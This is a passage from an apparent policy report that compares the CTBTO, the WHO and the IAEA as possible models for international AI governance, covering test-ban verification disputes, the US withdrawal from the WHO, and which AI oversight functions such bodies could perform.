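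If the treaty were in force, any party could request an inspection. The Executive Council, a body of 51 elected members that does not yet exist, would decide whether to approve it. The inspectors would have to reach the country to be inspected within six days of the request, and its government might get only 24 hours' notice. The government would have to let them in but could shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. Where it restricted access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it had complied with the treaty. The Council would then consider whether the inspected state had broken the treaty and whether the state that requested the inspection had abused its right to do so.

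A state that failed to correct a compliance problem could lose its rights under the treaty. The parties could also recommend joint measures against it or take the case to the United Nations. As with the IAEA, forcing a state to comply would therefore depend on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

In February 2026 the United States alleged that China had secretly tested a weapon at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020, which China denied. CTBTO stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were far too weak for the organization to identify their cause with confidence. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira explain that it cannot take the matter further because it lacks both inspections and a formal way to demand clarification.

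For now, the CTBTO can only rehearse inspections. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes a mock inspection in the Namibian desert in November 2026, with about 250 experts. It was the third large exercise, after Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Participants played the inspectors, the government under suspicion, or the states that had asked for the inspection. Russian experts took part. The exercises let the organization improve its equipment and procedures, but they cannot show whether a real government would open its test site.

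### Two readings of thirty years

On a hopeful reading, the CTBTO shows that an international body can work for decades without its treaty in force. It has survived changes of government, financial crises and a collapse in relations between its largest members. Countries holding out on ratification have kept contributing. China had an infrasound station certified in 2025. Russia finished its 32 facilities in the monitoring network in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna.

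The ban also seems to have had some effect on governments' behaviour. They carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and have carried out fewer than a dozen since. All the confirmed tests since then were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed. The treaty does not explain the whole decline, because the United States and Russia had already stopped testing, and a government that planned to test had good reason not to sign.

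A sceptic would say that monitoring survived because it imposes no obligations. No government has had to open a test site, answer a formal accusation or accept a verdict. The United States, China and Russia can support the network because each remains free to decide what the data mean.

Signatories have some obligations even though the treaty is not in force. They owe dues, and international law forbids them to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending. The Arms Control Association holds that this duty already bars every signatory from testing, and the five declared nuclear powers said in 2016 that a test would defeat the treaty's purpose. But the duty ends once a state makes clear that it does not intend to join. For states that have ratified, it applies only while entry into force is not "unduly delayed". After thirty years without entry into force, a signatory that wanted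 to test could find legal arguments for doing so.

Monitoring works better than inspection largely because shock waves and radioactive gases cross borders. North Korea never joined the treaty, but it could not stop stations elsewhere from detecting its tests. A government that refuses to host a station therefore gains little secrecy, and one that takes part receives data about its rivals. An inspection, by contrast, needs the suspected state's cooperation when that state may have most to hide. The hopeful reading therefore holds up well for information that others can gather from outside a country, but the sceptical reading holds up better for information that only the country can give access to.

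North Korea announced its tests, so even the network's detection record includes no case of proving that a member tested and lied about it. Nobody knows whether other governments would accept such a finding, and the accused government would be the least likely to.

### AI functions on a provisional footing

Scientific assessment is the task best suited to a provisional AI body. The body could test models, or collect tests that others had run, and give every member the same results without ruling on any state's conduct. The CTBTO's data centre already works this way. The main weakness would be access, because an assessor needs a company's cooperation to examine a model before release, whereas a seismic station needs no permission from the country where an explosion takes place.

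Standard setting does not need a treaty in force either. The CTBTO's members have spent decades in working groups agreeing on technical specifications and inspection procedures, although the inspection rules cannot bind them until the treaty enters into force. Governments and companies could adopt AI testing standards written in the same way whenever they were ready. A state could ignore a standard it disliked, as it can with most international standards.

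Incident notification could begin only in part. The CTBTO's sensors register an undersea earthquake whether or not anyone reports it, so tsunami-warning centres can use their readings. But an accident inside an AI company may leave no trace outside it, so a body without legal force would hear mainly about incidents its members chose to disclose. A contact point and a common reporting form would still be useful, especially for accidents that had already spread across borders and that governments could hardly conceal.

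Most verification of agreed limits would have to wait until a treaty entered into force. Before then, a provisional body could collect satellite images, electricity data and customs records without entering a building. These can help to show where large numbers of chips are, but not what a data centre is computing. To find that out, inspectors would need access that a provisional body could not demand. It could prepare by writing procedures and practising at data centres whose owners volunteered, as the CTBTO practises in Namibia. But AI changes so fast that inspection methods could be out of date long before a treaty as slow as the CTBT entered into force. The CTBTO's task is more stable because the physics of nuclear explosions has not changed since 1996.

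The CTBTO would struggle to take on even the easier functions. Its mandate covers only the test ban. The signatories cannot amend the treaty until it is in force, and after that any single party could block an amendment by voting against it. They might be able to widen the Preparatory Commission's work by a new resolution, but they would have to find money for it while the budget is frozen.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have also resisted this kind of addition before. During the test ban talks in the 1990s, Sweden, Egypt and Brazil proposed that the IAEA run the new treaty, and the agency presented its case to the negotiators four times. The United States and China strongly opposed the idea, and the treaty got a separate organization in the same city. Their attitudes may have changed since then, but detecting nuclear explosions was much closer to the IAEA's existing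 work than assessing AI would be to the CTBTO's.

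## Russia's withdrawal of ratification and the dispute over renewed testing

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty in November 2023, saying it wanted parity with the United States. Both countries have since talked of testing again, and the United States has accused Russia and China of already doing so in secret.

### How Russia withdrew

Vladimir Putin raised the idea of withdrawing Russia's ratification in a speech on 5 October 2023. The Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the bill by 415 votes to none on 18 October. The upper house approved it by 156 to none a week later, and Putin signed it on 2 November. The CTBTO tried to prevent the withdrawal. According to ThePrint's *What’s the nuclear test ban treaty* (2023), Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's ambassador to the international organizations in Vienna, described several meetings and phone calls with Floyd, the CTBTO's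 head, in a single week. The Russians told Floyd that the withdrawal was a "mirror" response to the position of the United States, which had never ratified the treaty. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, called the decision a significant step in the wrong direction.

Withdrawing ratification is different from leaving a treaty. The CTBT lets a party leave with six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. This clause applies only once the treaty is in force, so Russia did not have to meet either condition. As a signatory, it kept its seat and vote in the Preparatory Commission and its access to the monitoring data. It also kept its monitoring stations running. Floyd told Chernenko that he had visited the newest one in early 2026, and he praised the competence of the Russian specialists who operate the stations.

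Russia also kept a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025) traces this duty to Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The withdrawal may have formally tightened the duty, because Russia can no longer rely on the exception for undue delay in the treaty's entry into force, which covers only states that have ratified. Russia can now end the duty only by declaring that it will not join the CTBT. Neither Russia nor the United States has made such a declaration, but either could do so by letter. The United States sent such a letter about the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court in 2002, and Russia did the same in 2016.

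Russia gave up almost nothing by withdrawing its ratification. The other signatories had no penalty to impose, and Russia could use the American failure to ratify as an excuse. An AI agreement could have the same problem. If China ratified a limit on large training runs and the United States only signed it, China could later withdraw its ratification, cite the US failure to ratify, and keep its seat, vote and access to data. Other countries also reverse their commitments, as the United States did when it left the WHO.

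One precaution would be for rivals to ratify together, so that neither spends years waiting for the other. Floyd proposed this for the United States, Russia and China in April 2026, according to the news agency AP. A treaty could also reserve some benefits for states that ratify, so that they would lose something by withdrawing. If the CTBTO had shared its data only with those states, Russia would have had more to lose in 2023. But the United States and China, which have not ratified, would have received no data and might never have agreed to host stations.

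### Threats to test again

The withdrawal did not lead to a Russian nuclear test. Moscow promised to keep its voluntary moratorium on testing as long as Washington kept its own. President Trump put this arrangement in doubt on the night of 29 October 2025, when he wrote on social media that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" and that the process would begin immediately. Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo, the Poseidon, but these were tests of delivery systems and involved no nuclear explosion.

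Trump's meaning was unclear. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that he could have meant full-scale underground explosions, very small ones, or experiments with no nuclear explosion at all. Within days the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the American test site, gave the mildest interpretation, saying there would be system tests and "non-critical" tests but no nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless ordered his military to draw up options for resuming tests. His deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia would test only if the United States did so first.

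Wright's assurance did not settle whether the United States would resume explosive testing. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' own moratoria (DiNanno, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). On 17 February his colleague Christopher Yeaw said in Washington that the United States "will return to testing". He ruled out giant explosions in the atmosphere and said that China and Russia had set the standard to match. AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026) reported this as a sign that the United States was ready for low-yield tests, although Yeaw gave no date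 and left the decision to Trump. American officials have thus promised both that there will be no nuclear explosions and that the United States will match two countries it accuses of conducting them.

Floyd has responded with warnings and visits, as his office allows him to do little else. In Moscow in early 2026, he argued to Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov that no state would gain from an unconstrained return to testing. In April, he warned reporters at the UN of a spiral that might never stop. By then he had met State Department officials but was still hoping to see Secretary of State Marco Rubio.

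By the autumn of 2026, no government had openly tested a nuclear weapon. In November, Ulyanov told Kommersant that Russia would have to respond if the United States "or other states" tested. This was broader than Ryabkov's condition, since it also covered a Chinese or North Korean test. Days earlier, Rubio had announced that Trump wanted a three-way summit on nuclear weapons with Russia and China.

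### The accusations of very small tests

The American argument for testing "on an equal basis" depends on the claim that Russia and China already test at very low yields. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), maintains that the five nuclear powers in the NPT all set the threshold at a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off the next. "Subcritical" experiments stay below that threshold and are legal. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, are less confident than Kimball in this understanding. They consider the threshold more political than technical because it is hard to say exactly where a subcritical experiment ends. Legal and illegal experiments can both use chemical explosives and plutonium in a tunnel,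 and can look alike from outside.

US officials have made the claim against Russia for years. In 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" carrying out low-yield tests, and the State Department's yearly compliance reports have since repeated that Russia was not keeping its moratorium. The department was much more careful about China. In August 2019 it said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" in the previous year, but it did not conclude that China had broken its commitments. After some news outlets reported the department's 2020 report as a finding, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stressed that it too had raised only "concerns". According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, DiNanno's speech contained the first direct accusation that China had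 violated its obligations as a signatory.

Russia and China deny the charges and have made their own against the United States. Russia has questioned experiments with chemical explosives that American scientists carried out in a Nevada tunnel in October 2023 and May 2024. The United States says the experiments help it detect other countries' small nuclear tests. Without inspections, neither side can show the other that it is telling the truth.

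Small tests can have military value. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which judged that explosions below 100 tons could help a country check the safety of its warheads and develop simple low-yield ones. Explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it improve the design of the implosion that sets off a bomb. A country could still do both kinds of work under a ban that monitors can enforce only above 500 tons.

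### What the sensors recorded on 22 June 2020

DiNanno accused China of conducting a test in 2020, for which he gave no yield, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He said China hid its activities by "decoupling", or setting off a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said the same day that the CTBTO's network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time, and that later analysis had not changed this. But he was responding to reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes. On 17 February, after more questions from the press, he disclosed the two tremors that the network had picked up, both too weak for it to identify their cause. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the first might reasonably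 have thought that the network's data ruled out a Chinese test.

Yeaw argued the opposite, citing a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station of the same network in Kazakhstan. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Six days later in Geneva, Newsday reports, he called it a "probable explosion", based on comparisons with past earthquakes and explosions, and said the signal did not resemble mine blasting. He declined to answer when a reporter asked whether Washington had other intelligence, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

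NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that specializes in seismology, examined the signal independently. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and mostly produces compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion. But it cautioned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

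The location evidence is inconclusive. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and Rusten places both more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the test site at Lop Nor. If those positions are right, a single explosion at the site would explain neither event. But NORSAR warned that it could not determine the position precisely. Satellite images were also inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They noted that China could have used another part of the very large site, or the same tunnels without leaving a visible trace.

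Decoupling, which muffles an explosion, makes the signal's small size harder to interpret. According to the National Academies report, it has reduced the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of up to 70 in salt, and would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. A 300-ton test would then look like one of about 4 tons in salt, or 8 to 15 tons in rock. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nor is suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang says China's past tests there were in granite and other rock. Near a known test site, sensors may detect explosions of only a few tons, because analysts can compare the signal with recordings of earlier tests. So sensors might well detect a decoupled 300-ton test, but only as a tremor too faint to identify.

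China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing, but it could have made its denial easier to believe by allowing closer monitoring. Yeaw complained that China had refused to let seismic stations stand as close to Lop Nor as the United States allows near its own Nevada site. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites an earlier American complaint that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its sensors. None of this proves that China conducted a test, and a government may have other reasons for keeping sensors away from a military site.

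Floyd was able to be firmer about Iran. In April 2026, the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported that he had rejected social media claims that two seismic events there in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. The Chinese case has been more awkward for the CTBTO, partly because of its own public claims. In October 2025, Floyd (2025) promised in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Less than four months later, he had to explain why it could not identify one below 500 tonnes. A monitoring body has reason to state its limits before a dispute, because an accuser will otherwise treat them as an excuse.

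### Settling disputes below the threshold

Until the treaty's own inspections become available, governments could agree on voluntary measures. Rusten suggests putting standardized neutron detectors at the test sites, which could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits. Campaigners recommended such measures in 2005, but some states dismissed them as premature. The head of the US nuclear weapons agency publicly backed the idea in 2023, but the three governments have not yet adopted any such measures.

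Some violations of a limit on AI training would be hard to detect, like nuclear tests below the 500-tonne threshold, because a developer could split a forbidden training run among several sites or mix it with ordinary commercial work. If Washington accused a Chinese company of breaking the limit, or Beijing accused an American one, both governments could cite the same electricity records, as American officials and the CTBTO cited the same seismic network. Each government would probably believe its own intelligence services. The agreement would need to give both governments a way to demand an explanation and access to the site from its first day.

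Without such access, they could set the limit no lower than outside monitors can check. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest such a limit for nuclear weapons as a fallback if Washington insists on testing. States would permit explosions below perhaps 500 tons and monitor them openly. Rodgers and Bermudez concede that this might weaken the norm against testing. For AI, the drawback would grow over time, because better algorithms keep increasing what a developer can achieve with a training run just under the limit.

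## The United States' exit from the WHO

The United States stopped paying the WHO, recalled its staff and declared on 22 January 2026 that its membership was over. This was a much fuller break than Russia's with the CTBTO, since Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty but stayed in the organization. The WHO has not accepted the US declaration, and under its rules the United States may still be a member. For an AI governance function at the WHO, the loss of US participation matters more than this legal dispute, but the dispute affects how easily a later US government could rejoin.

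### A right to leave that only one member has

The WHO's Constitution gives members no general right to leave. In Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*, Steven Solomon, the WHO's principal legal officer, explains that the drafters left out a withdrawal clause in 1946 because they thought a universal organization would make the world safer from disease. According to Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist*, they made one exception by declaring that a member could withdraw if it found a later amendment to the Constitution unacceptable.

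The lack of a withdrawal clause worried the US Congress. Congress authorized membership by a joint resolution, which President Truman signed on 14 June 1948, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Health Organization (WHO)*. The resolution reserved a right to leave on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". Truman accepted the Constitution subject to this resolution, and the World Health Assembly unanimously approved his acceptance. Other countries argued during the debate that they needed the same right, according to Think Global Health's *The WHO Could Mend Its U.S. Breakup by Playing the Waiting Game*, but none obtained it.

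The United States gave the required year's notice but did not pay what it owed. It is still a member if payment is a condition of leaving, but if the payment requirement only creates a debt, it has left and still owes the money. The WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, put this question to the members in January 2026 without answering it. He also asked whether the "current" fiscal year in the payment requirement is 2025, when the notice arrived, or 2026, when the exit was due to take effect.

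Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, an analysis by legal scholars, concludes that payment is a condition of withdrawal and that the United States has not legally left. It relies on the wording and the record in Congress. At a hearing in 1947, the chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said the country would pay for the year in which it withdrew, so as not to "abruptly upset their financial arrangements". An early draft allowed only 90 days' notice, which may be why nobody specified which year was meant. According to the analysis, the United States must pay at least its dues through 2025.

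The American government has said little about the wording. An official told the Associated Press that the country had no duty to pay before leaving. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. says its divorce from WHO is final on Jan. 22* (2026), the State Department said that the WHO's failures in the pandemic had already cost Americans too much. That is a reason for not wanting to pay, but it doesn't address the 1948 text. Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a sovereign country may leave when it likes. But the United States wrote these terms itself, so the scholars' reading seems stronger.

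A court is unlikely to settle whether the exit is lawful. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University who also directs a WHO centre on health law, calls it unlawful and thinks the president needed Congress's approval to leave, because the United States joined through an act of Congress. But he sees no lawsuit and no movement in Congress that could stop the president.

### How much the United States owes

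News reports put the US debt to the WHO at between $130 million and $280 million. Tedros's report of January 2026 gave $260.6 million, or $130.3 million for each of 2024 and 2025, according to *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026). *After 78 years as a founding member, U.S. fully withdraws from WHO* (Stobbe and Shastri, 2026) gave just over $133 million for the same two years. Just Security breaks the lower figure down into $65 million for each year and about $3 million left over from 2023.

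The $65 million figure is half of $130.3 million, probably because it leaves out the half of the bill that the WHO charges in Swiss francs. WHO's *Statement of Account* (2020) lists American dues for 2020 of $57.9 million and, in a separate column, 59.1 million Swiss francs. The figures for 2026 fit this explanation. Just Security puts that year's American dues at over $77 million, but the United States owes 22% of all dues, or about $152 million according to the draft calculations in WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025).

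The reported figures of $278 million and $280 million probably include the remainder from 2023 and use a later exchange rate for the francs, since the franc rose against the dollar during 2025. The two years' dues as billed therefore come to about $260 million. The debt will keep growing as long as the WHO counts the United States as a member.

### How the exit unfolded

President Trump first gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO in July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021, before the one-year notice period ended. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14155 to withdraw again, and the government notified the UN Secretary-General two days later. American officials stopped attending WHO meetings that February.

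The two sides then gave conflicting accounts of the end of the notice period. On 22 January 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the country had "completed the legal withdrawal process". Two days later, the WHO (2026) said that it regretted the US "notification of withdrawal", which it said made both the United States and the world less safe, and that its governing bodies would consider the issues the notification raised. In the same statement, the WHO said it hoped the United States would return to active participation (Fox News, *World Health Organization says US withdrawal makes nation, world less safe*, 2026). The WHO kept the American flag that had flown outside its headquarters, saying that it had not approved the withdrawal.

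The Executive Board, which met from 2 February, avoided the question of the US withdrawal and made no recommendation. According to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026), Israel was the only one of the 34 members to comment on the withdrawal. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Argentina* that Israel wanted the WHO to accept the notice and stop discussing it, whatever the United States owed. China's delegate said that major countries should not use the WHO when it suited them and abandon it when it did not. The remarks that Fletcher quotes do not name the United States, but they were obviously aimed at it.

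On 21 May, one of the World Health Assembly's two main committees agreed to suspend the United States' vote from May 2027 if its dues for 2024 and 2025 remained unpaid. The committee agreed by consensus and without debate, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. Nine developing countries in arrears face the same penalty. Gian Luca Burci, a former legal counsel of the WHO, called the decision consequential because it implies that the United States is still a member, since an organization has no reason to suspend the vote of a country that has left. But the members used their ordinary procedure for late payers, so they did not have to rule on whether the exit was valid.

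The WHO's website still lists the American notification of withdrawal as "pending consideration" by its governing bodies. *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*, an overview by the American health policy research organization KFF, puts the membership at 193, one fewer than before. The threat to the American vote and the demand for money put little pressure on a government that does not want to take part.

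### Washington's reasons and the replies

In CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the government attributes the withdrawal to the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform afterwards and the political influence of its members. It says the WHO declared an emergency too late, praised China despite signs that Beijing was underreporting cases, played down transmission by people without symptoms and was slow to admit that the virus spread through the air. In a joint statement quoted by Fletcher, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. described the WHO's agenda as "driven by nations hostile to American interests".

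The WHO replied that it had acted quickly, shared what it knew and advised governments on the best evidence available. It said it had recommended masks, vaccines and distancing, but never mandates or lockdowns. This answers the complaint that it imposed restrictions, but does little to answer the one about airborne spread. Stobbe and Shastri note that the WHO at one point advised people against wearing masks and did not officially reverse its position on airborne transmission until 2024.

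The charge of Chinese influence is harder to judge. The American statement says that a WHO report rejected the idea that scientists created the virus, although China had withheld genetic sequences from early patients and information about laboratories in Wuhan. But NDTV's *China Announces Candidate For WHO Chief* reports that the WHO's investigations have been inconclusive, that all hypotheses remain open, and that Tedros has urged Beijing to hand over the early sequences, which he could not compel it to do. This lack of power may explain part of the WHO's apparent deference to China, since an organization that needs a government's permission to investigate has reason to stay on good terms with it. That would explain the WHO's early praise for China, though it would not make the praise accurate.

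WHO members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024 and adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but Washington objects that these were the wrong reforms. In the executive order, Trump also complained that the United States paid unfairly more than countries with larger populations, such as China. But the WHO's dues, like the IAEA's, follow the UN scale. Four weeks before Trump signed the order, the UN General Assembly had approved a new scale that would raise China's share from 15% to 20%, close to the American 22%. The complaint is stronger for voluntary contributions, because those from the United States far exceeded its dues.

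Some of the WHO's supporters accept part of the criticism. Peter Singer, a former adviser to Tedros, wrote that the WHO's decisions on the pandemic's origins, transmission and quarantine seem to have damaged trust, even where they were scientifically defensible. He wants the WHO to challenge its own decisions more systematically during a crisis. Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), argued that leaving would not produce reform and would give the United States "less say and less warning".

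### Money, staff and data

According to HHS, the United States had recently been paying about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* puts the US share of the WHO's operating budget at about 20%. In May 2025, WHO members cut the base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

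The other members also raised their dues by 20% (WHO, 2025), but did not divide the American share among themselves. On the WHO's draft figures, the increase brings in about $90 million more a year, roughly an eighth of what the United States used to give. More than half of that comes from China, whose yearly dues rise by $50 million to $138 million. In January 2026 the WHO was still about $1 billion short for the two-year period.

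The WHO's staff shrank by a quarter. According to internal documents obtained by Reuters and cited in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (林, 2026), 2,371 of the 9,401 people employed in early 2025 had since left, some voluntarily. The WHO also merged 76 headquarters departments into 34. The American exit does not account for all of these losses, because other donors had also cut their aid. Tedros has since said the organization is on a stable footing.

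China has gained influence, though it has not replaced the American money. It now pays the most in dues. In May 2025 its vice-premier promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that 17 months later there was no public record of any payment. In October 2026 Beijing nominated Song Li, a specialist in maternal health, as the next Director-General. She is one of seven known candidates, and the Assembly will choose among up to three nominees in May 2027, just as the American vote is due to lapse. Her election would make it easier for Washington to press its complaint about Chinese influence and harder for it to justify rejoining.

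The United States has lost information as well. Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M* quotes the president of the Infectious Diseases Society of America as saying that the country would no longer take part in the WHO's global influenza network, which tracks circulating strains so that manufacturers can update each year's vaccine. American officials admitted in January that they had not yet found a way to replace the lost foreign data that could give early warning of a pandemic. They hope to get it through agreements with individual countries, and had signed about 15 health deals by then, mostly in Africa. Gostin doubts that they can reach more than a couple of dozen agreements, or that China would sign one.

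Schaefer, who defends the exit, hopes the United States can keep using a WHO platform that searches public sources for signs of outbreaks, because building another one would be very difficult. CDC scientists still joined the WHO's flu vaccine meeting in early 2025, after the United States had given notice of withdrawal, and an American official said in January 2026 that the government was considering sending them again.

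### Argentina and the health regulations

Argentina announced its departure in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump's order, and gave formal notice in March. It had never reserved a right to leave. Its government relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some circumstances lets a state withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Tedros advised the members to treat the notice as ineffective. The members were divided, and the Board sent the Assembly a draft by Argentina and Israel that would have acknowledged the withdrawal.

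The Assembly chose a compromise. It took note of Argentina's communication, welcomed the country's future cooperation and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. This left Argentina free to stay away while other governments could still regard it as a member. It also avoided setting a precedent for withdrawal that other countries could use. Israel's representative had told the Board in February that strong voices in his country also wanted to leave.

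Argentina has kept the parts of the system it finds useful. It remains in the Pan American Health Organization, a separate body that also serves as the WHO's regional office, and buys vaccines through that body's fund. Its ambassador promised to keep reporting outbreaks under the International Health Regulations. Early in 2026, a cluster of hantavirus cases appeared on a cruise ship that had left an Argentine port. Think Global Health reports that it was unclear which organization Argentina had to notify and whether the WHO's emergency procedures applied to Argentina.

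The United States has also stayed in the Pan American Health Organization, though it is behind on its dues. It has distanced itself further from the health regulations than Argentina has. In July 2025 Kennedy and Rubio rejected the 2024 amendments, which include a new "pandemic emergency" alert. *Just 3 Nations Reject UN Pandemic Declaration*, published in The Gold Report, a newsletter hostile to the WHO, reports the government's reasons. Officials argued that the amendments were vague, gave the WHO too much power over countries' responses to outbreaks and could encourage censorship and digital health surveillance. They also objected that an international body could press for lockdowns without Senate review.

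A state that rejects amendments to the regulations normally remains bound by the earlier version. If the American exit is valid, however, it is doubtful that the earlier version still binds the United States. The dispute over unpaid dues therefore has a practical consequence: other countries cannot be sure whether the United States has a legal duty to warn them of an outbreak.

### The Soviet bloc's absence and return

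A great power has left the WHO before and later returned. The Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia gave notice in 1949, and other communist states in Eastern Europe followed. Some accounts put the total at seven countries, while Think Global Health lists nine. These states stopped paying, which left a large gap in the budget. Brock Chisholm, the Director-General at the time, pointed out that the Constitution had no withdrawal clause and classed them as "inactive" members who could resume their seats.

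The Soviet Union announced its return to the WHO in 1955, two years after Stalin died. By 1956 the absent European states were back. The WHO asked for only 5% of the dues they had missed and did not make them reapply for membership. The United Nations made a similar arrangement with Indonesia, which left in 1965 and later paid 10% of its arrears. In both cases the small payment supported the claim that the countries had never stopped being members.

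The WHO appears to be keeping the same route open for the United States. Think Global Health argues that this could spare a future president from seeking a two-thirds Senate vote to rejoin. That may overstate the obstacle, since Congress approved membership in 1948 by joint resolution, which needs only simple majorities. But any vote would be harder than resuming payment and sending a delegation.

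Waiting for the United States to return is likely to achieve less than waiting for the Soviet Union did, for two reasons. The Soviet Union, unlike the United States, had never reserved a right to leave, so the WHO had a stronger case for refusing its notice. The Soviet return also lasted, whereas the United States has given notice, cancelled it and given notice again within five years. A new administration could bring the country back in 2029 and its successor could withdraw again, so organizations that depend on American money or data would have to plan for that. A seven-year absence like the Soviet one would also do far more damage to work on AI, because the technology changes so quickly. Seven years before the American exit, the best-known language model was GPT-2, which struggled to keep a short story coherent.

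### What the WHO could still do on AI

The WHO's Constitution confines it to health, so it could deal with the strongest general-purpose models only through their effects on health, such as medical advice to patients or help with making pathogens. The American absence has harmed the WHO's standard setting less than its other work. Members adopted more than 20 decisions and 13 resolutions at the Assembly of May 2026, which EpiNews' *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* describes as the first without the United States. In one, they asked the WHO for guidance on reading medical scans remotely and called for strong governance and clinical oversight of AI in radiology. In another, they asked for guidance on monitoring the safety of medicines, where they expect AI to become more useful.

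American companies might follow such standards to sell medical software abroad, even if their government ignored them. The Assembly can also adopt binding regulations on diagnostic procedures, so rules for diagnostic AI might not have to remain voluntary. But the United States would have no part in writing the rules and could promote its own.

The WHO could also carry out *scientific assessment* of AI's effects on health. The United States has formally withdrawn from the WHO's technical working groups, but American academics can still contribute as individuals. The influenza meetings suggest that government scientists might occasionally join them when the US government sees a benefit. But assessing whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen would often require unpublished test results from American companies. The companies could supply these voluntarily, but they would be helping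 an organization that their government accuses of serving hostile countries. Without the results, the WHO could still study how hospitals and patients use AI, because much of that evidence is in countries that remain members.

*Incident notification* would work for the remaining members but not for the United States, where many of the incidents would begin. Members could agree to report cases in which medical AI harmed patients, and the WHO could search public sources for others, as it does for outbreaks. Argentina's promise to keep reporting diseases shows that a country may cooperate after it has left, but the confusion over the cruise ship shows how uncertain such cooperation can be. If an American laboratory discovered that its model had helped someone design a dangerous virus, the WHO would have no clear right to be told and might learn of the danger only when people fell ill.

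The WHO could not verify agreed limits on the training of the strongest models because it has no access to American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI computing power. An American return alone would not provide that access, since the WHO has no right to inspect a laboratory or data centre without the government's consent. China was a full member throughout the pandemic and still withheld the early virus sequences.

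## The IAEA Board of Governors and the charge of politicization

Almost every AI power belongs to the IAEA, whose Board of Governors can find that a member has broken its obligations. Any body that verified limits on AI would need similar authority. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and reported the breach to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Iran, Russia and China rejected both decisions as political. The charge of politicization covers several complaints, some far better supported by the record than others.

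### Who sits on the Board

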